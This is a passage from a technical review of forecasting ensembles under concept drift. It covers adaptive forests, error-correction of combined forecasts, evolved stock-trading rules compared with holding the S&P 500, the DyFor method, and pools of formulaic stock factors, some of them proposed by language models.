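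### Updating the members or adding more of them

Cabrera Martin and colleagues conclude from their survey that adaptive ensembles consistently outperform static models when data drift. This comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from having several members and how much from updating them. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two effects. It uses artificial streams of 8,000 observations in which the correct answer depends on whether the sum of two inputs exceeds a cut-off, and the cut-off changes halfway through.

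After the largest change, an adaptive forest of ten trees recovered to an accuracy of about 98.5%. A forest without this adaptation reached only about 74.5%, roughly the same as a single tree. More trees barely helped when they all reflected the old relationship.

The adaptive forest recovers by continuing to train its existing trees on new observations and by replacing a tree when a detector finds that the tree's errors have risen. Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams from the moment of change and switched on these mechanisms one after another. Learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess error, the first replacement for 0.71% and later replacements for 0.56%. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because replacement could remove only the error that remained after learning.

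The forest started replacing trees sooner than a single adaptive tree did, because it acts as soon as any one of its ten detectors reacts. On average, the first replacement came at least four times sooner after a moderate change and about eight times sooner after a large one. Starting sooner probably added little accuracy, because the first replacement contributed so little to the recovery.

Fast recovery can also hide the change from the analyst. A common kind of monitor adds up a model's excess errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It detected all of the largest changes when applied to the forest that did not adapt, but none of them when applied to the adaptive forest, because the excess errors stopped before the total passed the threshold.

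These experiments used trees and standard forecasting methods, and an evolved formula does not update itself as these trees do. The closest equivalent to updating a tree is refitting the formula's constants on recent data, and the equivalent of replacing a tree is running a new search. *Concept Drift Detection with Variable Interaction Networks* (2021) used evolved formulas on simulated drift, including a communication channel that gradually clogs up. It fitted formulas to successive windows of data and tracked how the links between variables changed. This measure had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true drift, both for evolved formulas and for linear regression. The formulas were used to detect drift, so the result does not show how well they would have forecast during it.

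### Correcting the average

If all the members share a fault, the errors of their average tend to repeat. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, use this pattern to improve the next forecast:

corrected forecast = average forecast + γ × last error of the average

γ sets how much of the last error to add, and they suggest starting at 0.5. In the braking example, five formulas predict an average of 25 metres, but the car with worn brakes needs 30. Adding half of that 5-metre error raises the next forecast to 27.5 metres, which no weighted mean of the five predictions could reach.

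The effect depends on *r*, the correlation between one error of the average and the next. If the errors average zero and their variance is stable, the corrected forecast's mean squared error, relative to that of the plain average, is

1 + γ² − 2γ*r*

With γ = 0.5 this equals 1.25 − *r*, so the correction helps only if *r* is above 0.25. If successive errors are unrelated, it raises the squared error by 25%.

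Liu and Vasnev tested the correction on the average of two forecasts in simulations of 120 months. A break after month 60 changed the persistence of the forecasts' errors, which is the share of one month's error that carries over to the next on average. One version of the correction kept γ at 0.5, and the other estimated it each month from all past errors of the average. The table gives the squared error after the break relative to that of the uncorrected average, so values above 1 mean that the correction increased the error.

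| Persistence of the two forecasts' errors | First 12 months, γ = 0.5 | First 12 months, estimated γ | Later months, γ = 0.5 | Later months, estimated γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Rises from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Changes from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The formula explains the harm in the first row. Before the break, the correlation *r* for the average is about 0.73, so the estimated γ moves towards 0.73. After the break, *r* falls to about 0.15, and the formula gives a relative error of 1.31 for γ = 0.73 and 1.10 for γ = 0.5, close to the simulated results. The estimated correction increases the error more because it fits the old conditions better. It changes slowly, like an outdated voting weight, because its estimate still includes all the old data.

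In this case, the correction still lowered the squared error over the full ten years by about a quarter, because the gains before the break outweighed the losses after it. An analyst who looked only at the total would miss that the correction increased the error after the break.

These simulations changed how errors carry over from month to month but did not add a lasting bias. When the error is a bias *b* shared by all the members plus independent noise with variance σ², a correction with γ = 0.5 changes the expected squared error from *b*² + σ² to *b*²/4 + 1.25σ². The correction helps when the bias exceeds about 0.58 standard deviations of the noise.

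### The cost of fast recovery when nothing changes

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a design that many ensembles for drifting data follow. The program trains a new member on current data, weights all members by their performance on those data and drops those with the lowest weights. This removes outdated members quickly but handles recurring drift poorly, and training and storing many models takes a lot of computing time and memory.

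Dropping members can also reduce accuracy when nothing has changed, because detectors raise false alarms. In the adaptive forest that Minato and colleagues studied, detectors that checked for change after every observation caused a needless replacement about once every 170 observations. Each time, a barely trained tree replaced an established one, which could briefly increase errors. Checking less often would reduce this problem but delay the response to a real change.

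Weighting members by recent performance makes their ranking less reliable. Suppose two trees make independent errors and are right 95% and 94% of the time. The worse tree has the better record about 32% of the time over 100 observations, compared with about 15% over 1,000. This hardly matters if the weights are proportional to accuracy, because the two weights are almost equal. A wrong ranking matters more if the program keeps only the top-ranked tree, though choosing the worse tree here lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

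An ensemble can instead permanently keep members with short and long memories, so that some already suit the new conditions when a break occurs. It then needs no detector, but the short-memory members add noise in stable periods and the long-memory members slow the adjustment to a large jump, as in the earlier example with three windows.

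## Historical tests of evolved stock-trading rules

The trading experiment by Martín and colleagues is the most direct historical comparison between one evolved formula and an ensemble. The unchanged rule did best in the 2015 results described earlier, but those cover only one of the experiment's five test years. An ensemble did best over all five.

### The set-up

The experiment ran every strategy 30 times on daily S&P 500 prices from 2005 to 2017, with 2013 to 2017 as the test years. Each search evolved 500 rules over 50 generations and took about 1.2 seconds. The same team had found in *Evolution of trading strategies with flexible structures* (2019) that grammatical evolution produced simpler and more profitable rules than ordinary genetic programming on three sets of S&P 500 data.

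The search scored each rule by its log return after costs:

return = index's log returns on days invested + interest on days in cash + *n* ln[(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*)]

A log return is the natural logarithm of the final value divided by the starting value, and log returns add up across days and years. Here *n* is the number of times the rule buys and later sells, and *c* is the cost of a single purchase or sale, set at 0.25%, so each round trip takes 0.5 percentage points off the return. Log returns differ slightly from ordinary percentages, so the −16.9% from following the newest rule in 2015 is an ordinary loss of 15.5%.

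The main strategies are the four already described for 2015: keeping one rule all year, switching to the newest rule each day, following a simple majority of the newest rules, and voting with inertia. The vote with inertia starts with a simple majority, then changes position only when the rules strongly agree.

Martín and colleagues illustrate inertia with five rules and a threshold of four votes:

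| Day | Rules for the index | Rules for cash | Simple majority | Vote with inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | index | index |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | cash | index |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | cash | cash |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | index | cash |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | index | index |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | cash | index |

On day 2, three of the five rules signal cash, a majority but one vote short of the threshold, so the investor keeps the index until day 3. After the first purchase, the investor changes position three times under the simple majority, at a cost of 0.75%, and twice under the vote with inertia, at a cost of 0.50%. The drawback of the vote with inertia is that both changes come a day later than under the simple majority.

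### Returns before and after trading costs

The table gives mean yearly returns over the five test years and the 30 runs. Purchases and sales count as separate trades.

| Strategy | After costs | Before costs | Trades per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with inertia | 4.77% | 6.61% | 7.4 |
| Static rule | 2.55% | 3.73% | 4.7 |
| Simple majority | 2.09% | 6.66% | 18.3 |
| Weighted vote, 30% on the newest rule | 2.00% | 6.52% | 18.1 |
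| Weighted vote, 45% on the newest rule | 0.17% | 6.63% | 25.5 |
| Daily replacement | −3.96% | 7.21% | 44.6 |

After costs, the vote with inertia beat daily replacement by 8.7 percentage points a year, but before costs it was 0.6 points behind. Daily replacement made about 37 more trades a year, and at 0.25% each these cost 9.3 points, which accounts for the whole reversal. The simple majority also earned slightly less than daily replacement before costs. Averaged over these years, then, voting avoided expensive changes of position but did not choose better days to be invested than the newest single rule did.

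In 2015 daily replacement lost 6.3% before costs and the simple majority lost 4.8%, so some of the majority's advantage that year came from better timing. But in 2017 daily replacement did better before costs, earning 13.0% while the majority earned 9.6%.

The results were similar with weighted votes. Giving the newest rule more weight hardly changed the return before costs, but it increased the number of trades and so lowered the return after costs.

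Replacing the rule daily causes so many trades because the search penalises only the trades a rule makes within its own training window, not those made when today's rule signals a different position from yesterday's. In 2017 the strategy made 79 trades in about 250 trading days, roughly as many as if each day's rule were an independent draw with an 80% chance of signalling one position and a 20% chance of signalling the other. The real rules are not independent draws, but the comparison gives an idea of how many trades unstable rule selection can cause.

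The returns before costs do not show what would happen in a market without trading costs, because the search would no longer penalise trades and would therefore select different rules.

### Ensemble size and the crash of 2008

Martín and colleagues chose the form of the inertia vote by trying ensembles of 3 to 25 rules on data from 2012. Three rules with a unanimous vote did best. The other votes apparently used five rules, since the weighted ones have five weights. Any difference in results between the inertia vote and the simple majority may therefore reflect the number of rules as well as the threshold.

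With three rules, a two-thirds threshold is a simple majority. From 2009 to 2012, a simple majority of three rules earned 0.97% a year after costs, while a unanimous vote earned 4.46%. Inertia therefore helped even with the number of rules held fixed, although the researchers chose the design using these same years.

The advantage disappears in 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Martín and colleagues report averages for 2008–2012 and 2009–2012, and subtracting one total from the other gives the log return for 2008:

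| Number of rules | Two thirds must agree | Three quarters | Four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −21.7% | −24.2% | −24.2% |
| 9 | −29.8% | −36.1% | −45.0% |
| 13 | −40.0% | −43.5% | −47.6% |
| 25 | −46.3% | −48.7% | −50.5% |

In this table, losses were greater for larger ensembles and for higher thresholds. The University of Maryland's *S&P 500 Total Return Up in 80% of Past 78 Years (1942-2019)* (2020) gives the S&P 500's loss, with dividends included, as 37.0%, which is equivalent to a log return of −46.2%. The ensembles of 25 rules therefore did about as badly as buying and holding the index.

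In the crash year, adding rules and inertia made the results worse, probably because requiring strong agreement also delays sales that turn out to be right. The three-rule votes reacted sooner and avoided about half of the loss. One crash is little evidence, but it is the clearest abrupt change in the data. The test years from 2013 to 2017 contain nothing like it, so they favour inertia.

### Switching between single rules

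An investor can also limit trading without an ensemble. Martín, Quintana and Isasi (2021), in *Dynamic Generation of Investment Recommendations Using Grammatical Evolution*, tested a strategy that follows one active rule at a time. Each day a new search produces a candidate rule from the latest three years of data. The program keeps whichever of the two rules had the higher return over those three years and permanently discards the other.

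The comparison favours the candidate, because the search has just fitted it to those three years. The same period includes at least one day, and eventually many, that the active rule was not trained on. If a rule survives for long, then either it has kept earning well on new data or the searches have failed to find anything better.

On the same index and test years, the switching strategy earned 10.71% a year after costs and 11.56% before costs, with only 3.3 trades a year. The simple majority vote earned 2.09% and the more strongly weighted vote earned 0.17%. Unlike the votes, the switching strategy also clearly beat daily replacement before costs, by more than four percentage points a year, so low trading costs explain only part of its success.

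Martín and colleagues did not compare the switching strategy with their own inertia vote, but the figures for the simple majority are identical in the two papers, so the results can reasonably be compared. The switching strategy was ahead of the inertia vote in four of the five years and slightly behind in 2014. The researchers already knew how their earlier strategies had performed in those years when they published the new one, so this result does not independently confirm that switching works. According to the 2021 paper, the ensembles had five rules, which supports the suspicion that the inertia vote differed from the majority in size.

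The amount of searching may matter as much as the switching. The static strategy uses the result of one search, which takes about a second. The switching strategy runs about 250 searches a year on nearly identical data and keeps the best rule so far, so it depends much less on the luck of a single random seed. A fairer comparison would use the best static rule from 250 searches on the same three years of data. Neither paper tests such a rule, although the searches would take only about five minutes on the papers' hardware.

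### Holding the index

Neither paper compares its strategies with buying and holding the index. StatMuse's *stock market chart by year 2013 to 2024* lists returns of 29.6%, 11.54%, −0.73%, 9.84% and 18.74% for the five test years, excluding dividends. The corresponding log returns average 12.5% a year, or 12.0% after deducting the cost of one purchase and one sale each year, which the strategies also incur.

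The table sets this against the mean return of each strategy after costs, in per cent.

| Year | Index | Switching | Vote with inertia | Simple majority | Static | Daily replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 25.4 | 21.6 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| 2014 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 2015 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −5.1 | −9.0 | −1.6 | −16.9 |
| 2016 | 8.9 | 7.6 | −0.9 | −4.5 | 2.4 | −14.6 |
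| 2017 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −7.2 |

The two papers cover seven strategies over five years, with 30 runs of each, or more than a thousand yearly results. No strategy beat the index on average in any year. The best run of any strategy finished ahead of the index only in 2014, when a run using the vote with inertia led by just 0.06 percentage points.

At these average rates, $100 would have grown over five years to about $183 in the index, $171 with the switching strategy and $127 with the inertia vote. Daily replacement would have reduced it to $82. Including dividends would widen the index's lead over strategies that spend long periods in cash, since investors receive dividends only while holding shares. With dividends, the index had a mean log return of 14.7% a year, according to the University of Maryland's figures.

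In 2017 all 30 runs of the switching strategy made two trades and earned 17.18% before costs. According to DQYDJ's *The 2017 S&P 500 Return*, the index opened the year at 2,251.57 and closed it at 2,673.61. The logarithm of the ratio of these prices is 0.1718, so every run bought the index on the first day and held it until the last. The strategy's best run also matches the index, less the cost of one round trip, in the other four years. In 2015 and 2016 its median run equals its best, so at least half of the runs held the index all year.

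The switching strategy thus came closest to the index mainly by holding it. Holding the index also explains why the static rule beat every ensemble in 2015. The median static run earned −1.23% after costs, exactly the index's return minus the cost of buying and selling once. In 2016 the static rule again beat every ensemble, before and after costs, but its typical run earned only 0.4%. A minority of much better runs raised the mean to 2.4%.

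The market rose in four of the five test years, so holding cash usually reduced returns. A strategy that held the index on a random selection of a little over half the days would be expected to earn about 6.6% a year before costs, as the votes did. Martín and colleagues do not report how many days each strategy was invested, which would help separate good timing from exposure to a rising market.

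The tuning years, 2008 to 2012, include a crash and are a harder test of the index. The best configuration, a unanimous vote of three, lost 1.3% a year, while the index with dividends gained 1.6%. Dividends add about two points, so without them the index probably lost around half a percent a year, slightly less than the vote did. The rules protected the investor in 2008 but then missed much of the recovery.

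### What the 30 runs measure

The spread between runs can help distinguish the causes of failure. In 2017, every run of the static strategy searched the same three years of data, and only the seed differed. More than half of the runs produced a rule that stayed in cash all year and returned about 0.9%, while the best run earned 16.7% by holding the index. This spread is a clear case of selection instability, because the data were the same in every run.

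In 2013, static rules returned between 0.5% and 7.1%, while even the worst run of daily replacement returned 9.1%. An unlucky seed cannot explain this gap, because every static run did worse. Something affected all the rules fitted to 2010–2012, and refitting on newer data helped. The market may have changed, or 2013 may have contained combinations of prices and indicators that were rare in the training years, but the returns alone are not enough to tell which.

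Martín and colleagues found most differences between strategies statistically significant at the 1% level. Their tests treat the 30 runs as the observations, although all the runs share one price history. The results show that another set of seeds would probably give the same ranking on the same prices, but they provide almost no evidence about other years or markets. The low variance that both papers treat as reliability has the same limitation. Investors also care about how much the portfolio varies from month to month.

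Treating each year as one observation gives a more cautious answer. The inertia vote's yearly lead over the static rule was 10.4, 3.4, −3.5, −3.3 and 4.1 points, an average of 2.2. The standard error (the typical error of such an average) is 2.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The inertia vote's lead over the simple majority is steadier, averaging 2.7 points with a standard error of 0.8. That fits the explanation by trading costs, which recur every year whatever the market does, but five years is still a very small sample.

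### Earlier evolved rules and votes

The poor results against the index agree with the study that started this line of research. In *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, Allen and Karjalainen (1999) evolved rules for the S&P 500 on data from 1928 to 1995. They ran ten searches on each of ten seven-year periods and kept a rule only if it beat the index in the last two years of its period, which the search had not used to breed rules. This check, which the later experiments lack, guards against rules that did well by luck. It left 89 rules, which they then tested unchanged on all the years up to 1995.

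With the same cost of 0.25% per purchase or sale, the rules trailed the index by about 2% a year on average. They were behind it in nine of the ten test periods. The searches adapted to the cost they were given:

| Cost of one purchase or sale | Round trips per year | Return relative to the index, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | −1.0% |
| 0.25% | 3.8 | −2.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.4 | −2.4% |

The rules did have some ability to forecast. For 36 of the 89, the index's daily return was significantly higher on days when the rule was invested than on days when it was not. When Allen and Karjalainen took the best rule from each of eight periods and delayed its trades by one day, the average difference in daily returns fell from 0.07 to 0.02 percentage points. They conclude that the rules mostly exploited the tendency of one day's index movement to continue into the next, a pattern too short-lived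 to cover the cost of trading.

They also tried a simple ensemble, with equal amounts of money in each rule from the same period. The standard deviation of its yearly returns was 8.7%, compared with 10.0% for a typical rule and 14.7% for the index. With about nine rules per period, the earlier formula for averaging implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the returns of any two rules. The ensemble made returns smoother, but dividing money among rules that trail the index on average does not make them beat it.

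The evidence for voting is better in currency trading. Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1996), in *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, evolved 100 rules for each of six exchange rates on data from 1975 to 1980 and tested them on data from 1981 to 1995. The average rule earned 2.87% a year above interest after costs, and a majority vote of all 100 earned 3.67%. The vote did much better than the average rule for the two exchange rates involving the yen and somewhat worse for two others. Part of the gain may again come from lower trading costs, since opposing trades by different rules cancel out in a vote.

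Their results for the dollar against the German mark show the danger of relying on the single best rule. The average rule earned 6.05% a year in the test period. The rule with the best record in the selection period, 1978 to 1980, was one of only four out of 100 that lost money. It traded much more than the others, and Neely and colleagues attribute part of its loss to trading costs and the rest to overfitting. When they doubled the trading cost in the search, only one rule out of 100 lost money. Setting the cost above its real level can therefore screen out some bad rules before any vote.

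Later changes in currency markets affected many rules at once. In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Neely, Weller and Ulrich (2009) retested published trading rules on data from after the original studies. The profits of the 1970s and 1980s had been genuine, but for two common families of rules they had disappeared by the early 1990s. Returns to less-studied rules had also declined, though probably not to zero. A vote among rules from either of the two common families would by then have included no profitable rules.

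Several ensembles of evolved rules preceded the inertia vote. Martín and colleagues recount that Grosan and Abraham combined two kinds of genetic programming in 2006 and forecast an American and an Indian share index better than either kind did alone. In 2011 Wilson and colleagues applied one evolved rule to several time scales and took a majority vote. Adding time scales improved the results because the strategy stayed in the market longer and traded less, which is very close to the later finding about costs.

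In *Adaptive Trading with Grammatical Evolution* (2006), Dempsey, O'Neill and Brabazon had already updated a set of trading rules for the S&P 500 by continuing to evolve it as new data arrived. Martín and colleagues report that carrying the population of rules forward worked better than starting a new one at each step, but that there was little opportunity to beat the S&P 500. Starting each search from the previous day's population might also have reduced the needless disagreement between successive rules in the later experiment.

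### Work since 2021

Martín and colleagues (2021) suggest repeating their study on other assets and indices, but no such replication of either the inertia vote or the switching strategy appears to have been published. Newer research has mostly addressed other questions. *Evolving Financial Trading Strategies* (2025) evolves rules that use whole series of past values instead of single numbers, and tests variants of this method in different market scenarios. In *Comparative Analysis between Genetic Programming and Machine Learning Algorithms in Forecasting Financial Trends*, Pedroza and Silva compare genetic programming with five machine-learning methods on American and Japanese indices from 2015 to 2025. Other researchers evolve pools of formulas that rank individual stocks.

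A useful replication would give every strategy the same number of searches and rules, and compare them all with the index. It would also test a single rule that is slower to change position, for instance by trading only after the newest rule has given the same signal three days in a row. If that did as well as the unanimous vote of three rules, the ensemble would be unnecessary. The test years should include at least one crash, because the ranking of the voting methods reversed in 2008.

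## Evolved formulas for economic series, rivers and stock ranking

In the share-index experiments, trading costs and a rising market explained much of the difference between strategies. An analyst can judge forecasts of economic growth, inflation or groundwater by their errors alone, which makes a method's contribution easier to see. Formulas that rank shares against each other fall between these two cases, because a correlation measures how well they predict before any trading takes place.

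### Two competing windows and a store of old formulas

*Time Series Forecasting for Dynamic Environments* (Wagner, Michalewicz and colleagues, 2005) presents DyFor, short for Dynamic Forecasting Genetic Program, which adapts its formulas as conditions change and keeps old ones for later use. Users don't have to decide in advance how much history it should use. DyFor runs one search on a shorter window of recent data and another on a longer one, then uses the best formula from each to predict the next few observations. Both windows shrink if the shorter window's formula predicts better and grow if the longer window's does. DyFor then moves both windows forward by one observation and repeats the process.

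Suppose the windows hold 3 and 4 observations. While conditions are stable, the longer window usually gives better forecasts because it contains more relevant data, so the next pair holds 4 and 5. Once the windows straddle a break, the shorter one usually gives better forecasts because it contains less outdated data, so the windows shrink. They start growing again when they no longer include data from before the break.

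Each new search starts partly from random formulas and partly from pieces of the best earlier ones. A piece that has stopped being useful can survive in an inactive part of a formula's tree, for example one multiplied by *x* − *x*, which is always zero. Crossover can later move it back into an active part.

DyFor also stores whole formulas so that it can reuse parts of them when earlier conditions return (recurring drift). If the windows grow two or three times in a row, it treats conditions as stable and saves a few of its best formulas. If they shrink as many times in a row, it treats conditions as changed and adds pieces of the formulas saved in earlier stable periods, except the one that has just ended, to the population. These pieces spread only if they fit the new data.

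Wagner and colleagues first tested it on an artificial series of 60 values. The first and last 20 follow similar formulas, and the middle 20 follow a different one. The printed formula for the middle part, e^*x* + 2, must be a misprint, because it would give values above a billion. The table shows mean squared errors, averaged over 20 runs. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| Forecasts | Ordinary genetic programming | DyFor without stored formulas | DyFor with stored formulas |
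|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 | 40.04 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| Last 20 values | not reported | 5.89 | 2.07 |
| First 5 of these | not reported | 21.70 | 2.80 |
| Remaining 15 | not reported | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The stored formulas helped a lot just after the old conditions returned. After that, the version without them was more accurate, though the runs varied so much that this could be chance. The series was also an ideal case for memory, since its last part was built to resemble its first.

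### Growth and inflation in the United States

The second test used 29 monthly economic indicators to forecast quarterly growth of US gross domestic product from 1995 to early 2003, for a total of 33 forecasts. The improvement over ordinary genetic programming was much smaller here. In the main version of this test, Wagner and colleagues also averaged forecasts across runs, using for each quarter the 3 runs out of 20 that had been most accurate in the previous quarter.

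| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic programming, average run | 4.96 |
| DyFor without stored formulas, average run | 4.28 |
| DyFor with stored formulas, average run | 4.01 |
| DyFor, average of the three recently best runs | 3.50 |

DyFor mainly illustrates adaptation, but its last step, a small ensemble, reduced the error more than the stored formulas did. The gain may come from averaging or from picking runs that had recently done well. A plain average of all 20 runs would have helped to separate the two effects.

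They then compared this combination with published forecasting models, using three measures of fitness in the search. Squared error weights large misses heavily, absolute error weights them less, and the third measure mixes the two. The figures below are typical (root mean squared) errors in percentage points.

| Forecast | Growth, 1995–2003 | Inflation, 1970–1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Published rival | 1.85 | 2.4 |
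| DyFor, squared error | 1.87 | 2.3 |
| DyFor, mixture | 1.80 | 2.6 |
| DyFor, absolute error | 1.57 | 2.6 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that DyFor improved on its rivals in every experiment. However, no single fitness measure beat the rival in both tests. Squared error beat it only for inflation, and the other two measures only for growth. The researchers suggest that extreme values were mostly noise in the growth data but signs of real change in the inflation data. This is plausible, but an analyst would have had to know it beforehand to choose the right measure.

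The competing model for growth was itself an ensemble, which fit a separate linear regression to each of 30 indicators and combined their forecasts. It did about as well as two of the three versions of DyFor, whose formulas often had several hundred parts and took about 72 hours per run to evolve. For inflation, the competing model was a single linear regression on unemployment and past inflation.

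The inflation test better represents a changed environment, because inflation averaged 2.2% in the 1950s and 1960s and 7.1% in the test years. DyFor's advantage there was small at best. Its windows may have adjusted too slowly. The shorter one started at ten years and could shrink by only one month each month, so after a sudden break it would have taken five years to drop all the old data. In the growth test, Wagner and colleagues kept the window at ten years or longer.

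A formula can also include a rule for switching between forecasting methods as conditions change. In *Automatically Defined Templates for Improved Prediction of Non-stationary, Nonlinear Time Series*, Moskowitz (2016) evolved programs in which one branch detects the current conditions and others make the forecasts. One of his two designs significantly improved predictions for series that switch between regimes, while the other generally did worse than existing methods. Before trading costs, the better design outperformed holding the S&P 500, but nothing he tested did so after costs.

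### Averaged formulas for water

Laucelli, Babovic and colleagues (2007), in *Ensemble modeling approach for rainfall/groundwater balancing*, took a simple average of formulas from an unmodified symbolic regression program to make hydrological forecasts for the Piana di Brindisi, a plain in southern Italy. They divided the error into bias and variance and used the average to reduce the variance. They conclude that genetic programming can "greatly benefit" from this when forecasting physical systems.

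This agrees with the theory for stable conditions but is weaker evidence about changed ones. If farms began to pump much more groundwater, for example, formulas that use only rainfall would all overestimate the water level. In related work, *Multiple genetic programming* (2020) reports a significant improvement over a single genetic program in forecasting rainfall one month ahead.

### Scoring stocks with formulas

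A formulaic factor scores every stock each day to predict which will do better than the others. *QuantaAlpha* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a language model proposed. For each stock, the factor takes the correlation over 20 days between daily changes in price and in trading volume. It multiplies this by the stock's average rise between opening and closing over 5 days, then ranks the stocks by the result. The idea is that large institutions are probably buying when price and volume rise together.

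Researchers usually measure a factor's accuracy by its information coefficient (IC), which is the correlation, across all stocks on one day, between the factor's scores and the stocks' later returns. If five stocks have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then return 1%, −2%, 0%, 3% and 2%, the IC for that day is 0.58. Researchers average the daily figures over a long period. The rank IC is the same correlation calculated from ranks, so a few extreme returns cannot dominate it.

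Average ICs in practice are far lower, often between 0.01 and 0.05. With normally distributed scores and returns, an IC of 0.05 means that the higher-scoring of two stocks has the higher return about 51.6% of the time. An edge this small can still be valuable to an investor who holds many stocks and trades often, but luck can strongly affect which single factor is chosen.

### Filling a pool

Investors therefore usually combine a pool of factors. Suppose that *K* factors each have an IC of ρ and that the scores of any two have a correlation of *r*. If all the scores are on the same scale, their plain average has an IC of

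ρ / √[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*]

Ten factors with an IC of 0.02 have a combined IC of 0.046 if *r* is 0.1, but only 0.023 if *r* is 0.7. With a hundred factors, these figures rise to 0.061 and 0.024. Adding more factors of the same kind soon stops helping, as it does with averaged forecasts.

Search programs therefore limit how similar the factors in a pool may be. In one experiment, Han and colleagues ranked the candidates by their rank IC in 2021 and went down the list, adding a factor only if its absolute correlation with every factor already in the pool was below 0.7. AlphaForge, which generates formulas with neural networks, uses the same limit. *FactorBench* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) reports that it also requires an average IC of at least 0.03 in absolute value. During its search, AlphaSAGE, another generator, rewards formulas that differ from those already in its pool. A limit of 0.7 mainly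 removes near copies, because ten factors that all had a correlation of 0.7 with one another would add little to what one of them provides.

A pool of factors can grow too large. Han and colleagues ran their search for 15 rounds and got the best balance of return and risk after 11 or 12, with about 350 factors. Later rounds added redundant factors and made losses worse.

### Fixed and refitted weights

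A program can fix the factors' weights once or refit them over time. AlphaForge refits them, and AlphaSAGE can do so in an optional stage. A simple way to refit is to regress recent stock returns on the factors' scores and use the coefficients as weights until the next update.

Suppose two factors have uncorrelated scores and an IC of 0.03 each, so that equal weights give a combined IC of 0.042. If the first factor's IC then changes to −0.03, the combined IC with the old weights drops to zero. Removing the first factor brings it back to 0.03. Refitting the weights could restore it to 0.042 by giving the first factor a negative weight.

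Such a reversal is hard to recognise in time. The daily IC of Han and colleagues' combined forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.17. If a single factor varies as much, its average over 60 days has a standard error of about 0.022, which is as large as a typical factor's IC. Sixty days are therefore just about enough to notice a fall from 0.03 to −0.03, but when no change that large occurs, weights fitted to so few days would mostly follow noise. They would also cause extra trading.

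*FactorEngine* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates a factor's structure from its numbers. A language model proposes the structure, and a conventional search on the analyst's own computer then chooses numbers such as the length of a window. A correlation over 5 days and one over 60 days share a structure but can describe quite different market behaviour. This separation would let an analyst refit a factor's numbers on recent data without searching for new formulas. Lin and colleagues report that one version of their system had an IC 58% higher than that of Alpha158, a standard set of handwritten factors. They tested their own system, and the result measures the whole method, so we can't tell from it how much refitting would help.

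The main studies do not directly test the two choices that matter most here. Han and colleagues, and Wang and Ventre in their main results, compare pools with other pools but not with the best single factor chosen in advance. Neither study compares fixed with refitted weights. Wang and Ventre left out the adaptive stages of AlphaForge and AlphaSAGE so that they could combine every method's factors in the same way.

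### The Chinese market in 2023

Han and colleagues' system, QuantaAlpha, uses a language model to propose a market hypothesis and turn it into a formula and code. It then applies mutation and crossover to the whole sequence of steps. For their main test, Han and colleagues combined about 150 factors in a model made of decision trees, trained it on data from 2016 to 2020, and tested it on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from 2022 to 2025.

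In 2023 the IC of competing systems collapsed, while QuantaAlpha's held up. Han and colleagues attribute this to a change in the market. Before 2023, large companies favoured by institutions led the market, and prices followed fairly smooth trends. Investors then moved towards small companies and fashionable themes. Prices became noisier during the day and jumped more often overnight, so factors that relied on steady trends or regular reversals stopped working. This looks like concept drift, because the same scores no longer corresponded to the same returns.

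Not all of QuantaAlpha's own factors held up either. In 2023 the best factor, which measured how far prices jumped overnight relative to their recent range, had a rank IC of 0.079. The worst, which measured how much a price had moved up and down over ten days, had a rank IC of −0.072. The average was 0.006, and about 63% of the factors were above zero. An investor who relied on one factor could therefore have done very well or very badly.

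Over all four test years, the combined forecasts had a rank IC of about 0.045. In 2023 alone, the average factor's rank IC was about an eighth of that, while the best factor's was well above it. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the best factor can only be identified in hindsight, but it suggests that the pool was much safer than a factor picked at random. The pool worked even though its factors and the model that combined them came from data up to 2021, so weights do not always need frequent refitting.

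The explanation for 2023 is harder to assess, because Han and colleagues worked it out after seeing which factors had succeeded. A good test would be to predict in advance which factors should survive a similar change. Their system also had one favourable year in one market. When they applied the same factors unchanged to the CSI 500, an index of other Chinese companies, the factors pulled ahead of the rivals only after late 2024.

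A higher IC did not reliably mean higher profits. QuantaAlpha's best version had an IC of 0.047 and beat the index by 4.68% a year after costs. A set of 20 handwritten factors had an IC of 0.005 and beat it by 4.63%. One neural network that predicts returns directly had an IC of 0.042 but beat the index by 6.81%, with smaller losses along the way.

### Nine methods under one protocol

Wang and Ventre provide a more independent comparison. They ran nine search methods three times in each of five markets: the United States, Hong Kong, mainland China, Britain and Japan. The searches used data from 2017 to 2021 and produced 4,914 factors for predicting returns over the next 20 trading days. They used data from 2022 and 2023 for validation and tested the results on data from January 2024 to October 2025.

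Methods that search directly for a high IC, including genetic programming, often achieved high ICs in the training years. Much of this advantage disappeared in the validation years and generally did not return in the test years. This pattern looks more like formulas fitting noise than a steady change in the markets, which should have caused a further decline between validation and testing. However, a break in 2022 could have had the same effect. Factors from language models declined less, mainly because their training ICs were lower. On American or Japanese stocks, some methods did better in the test years than in the training years.

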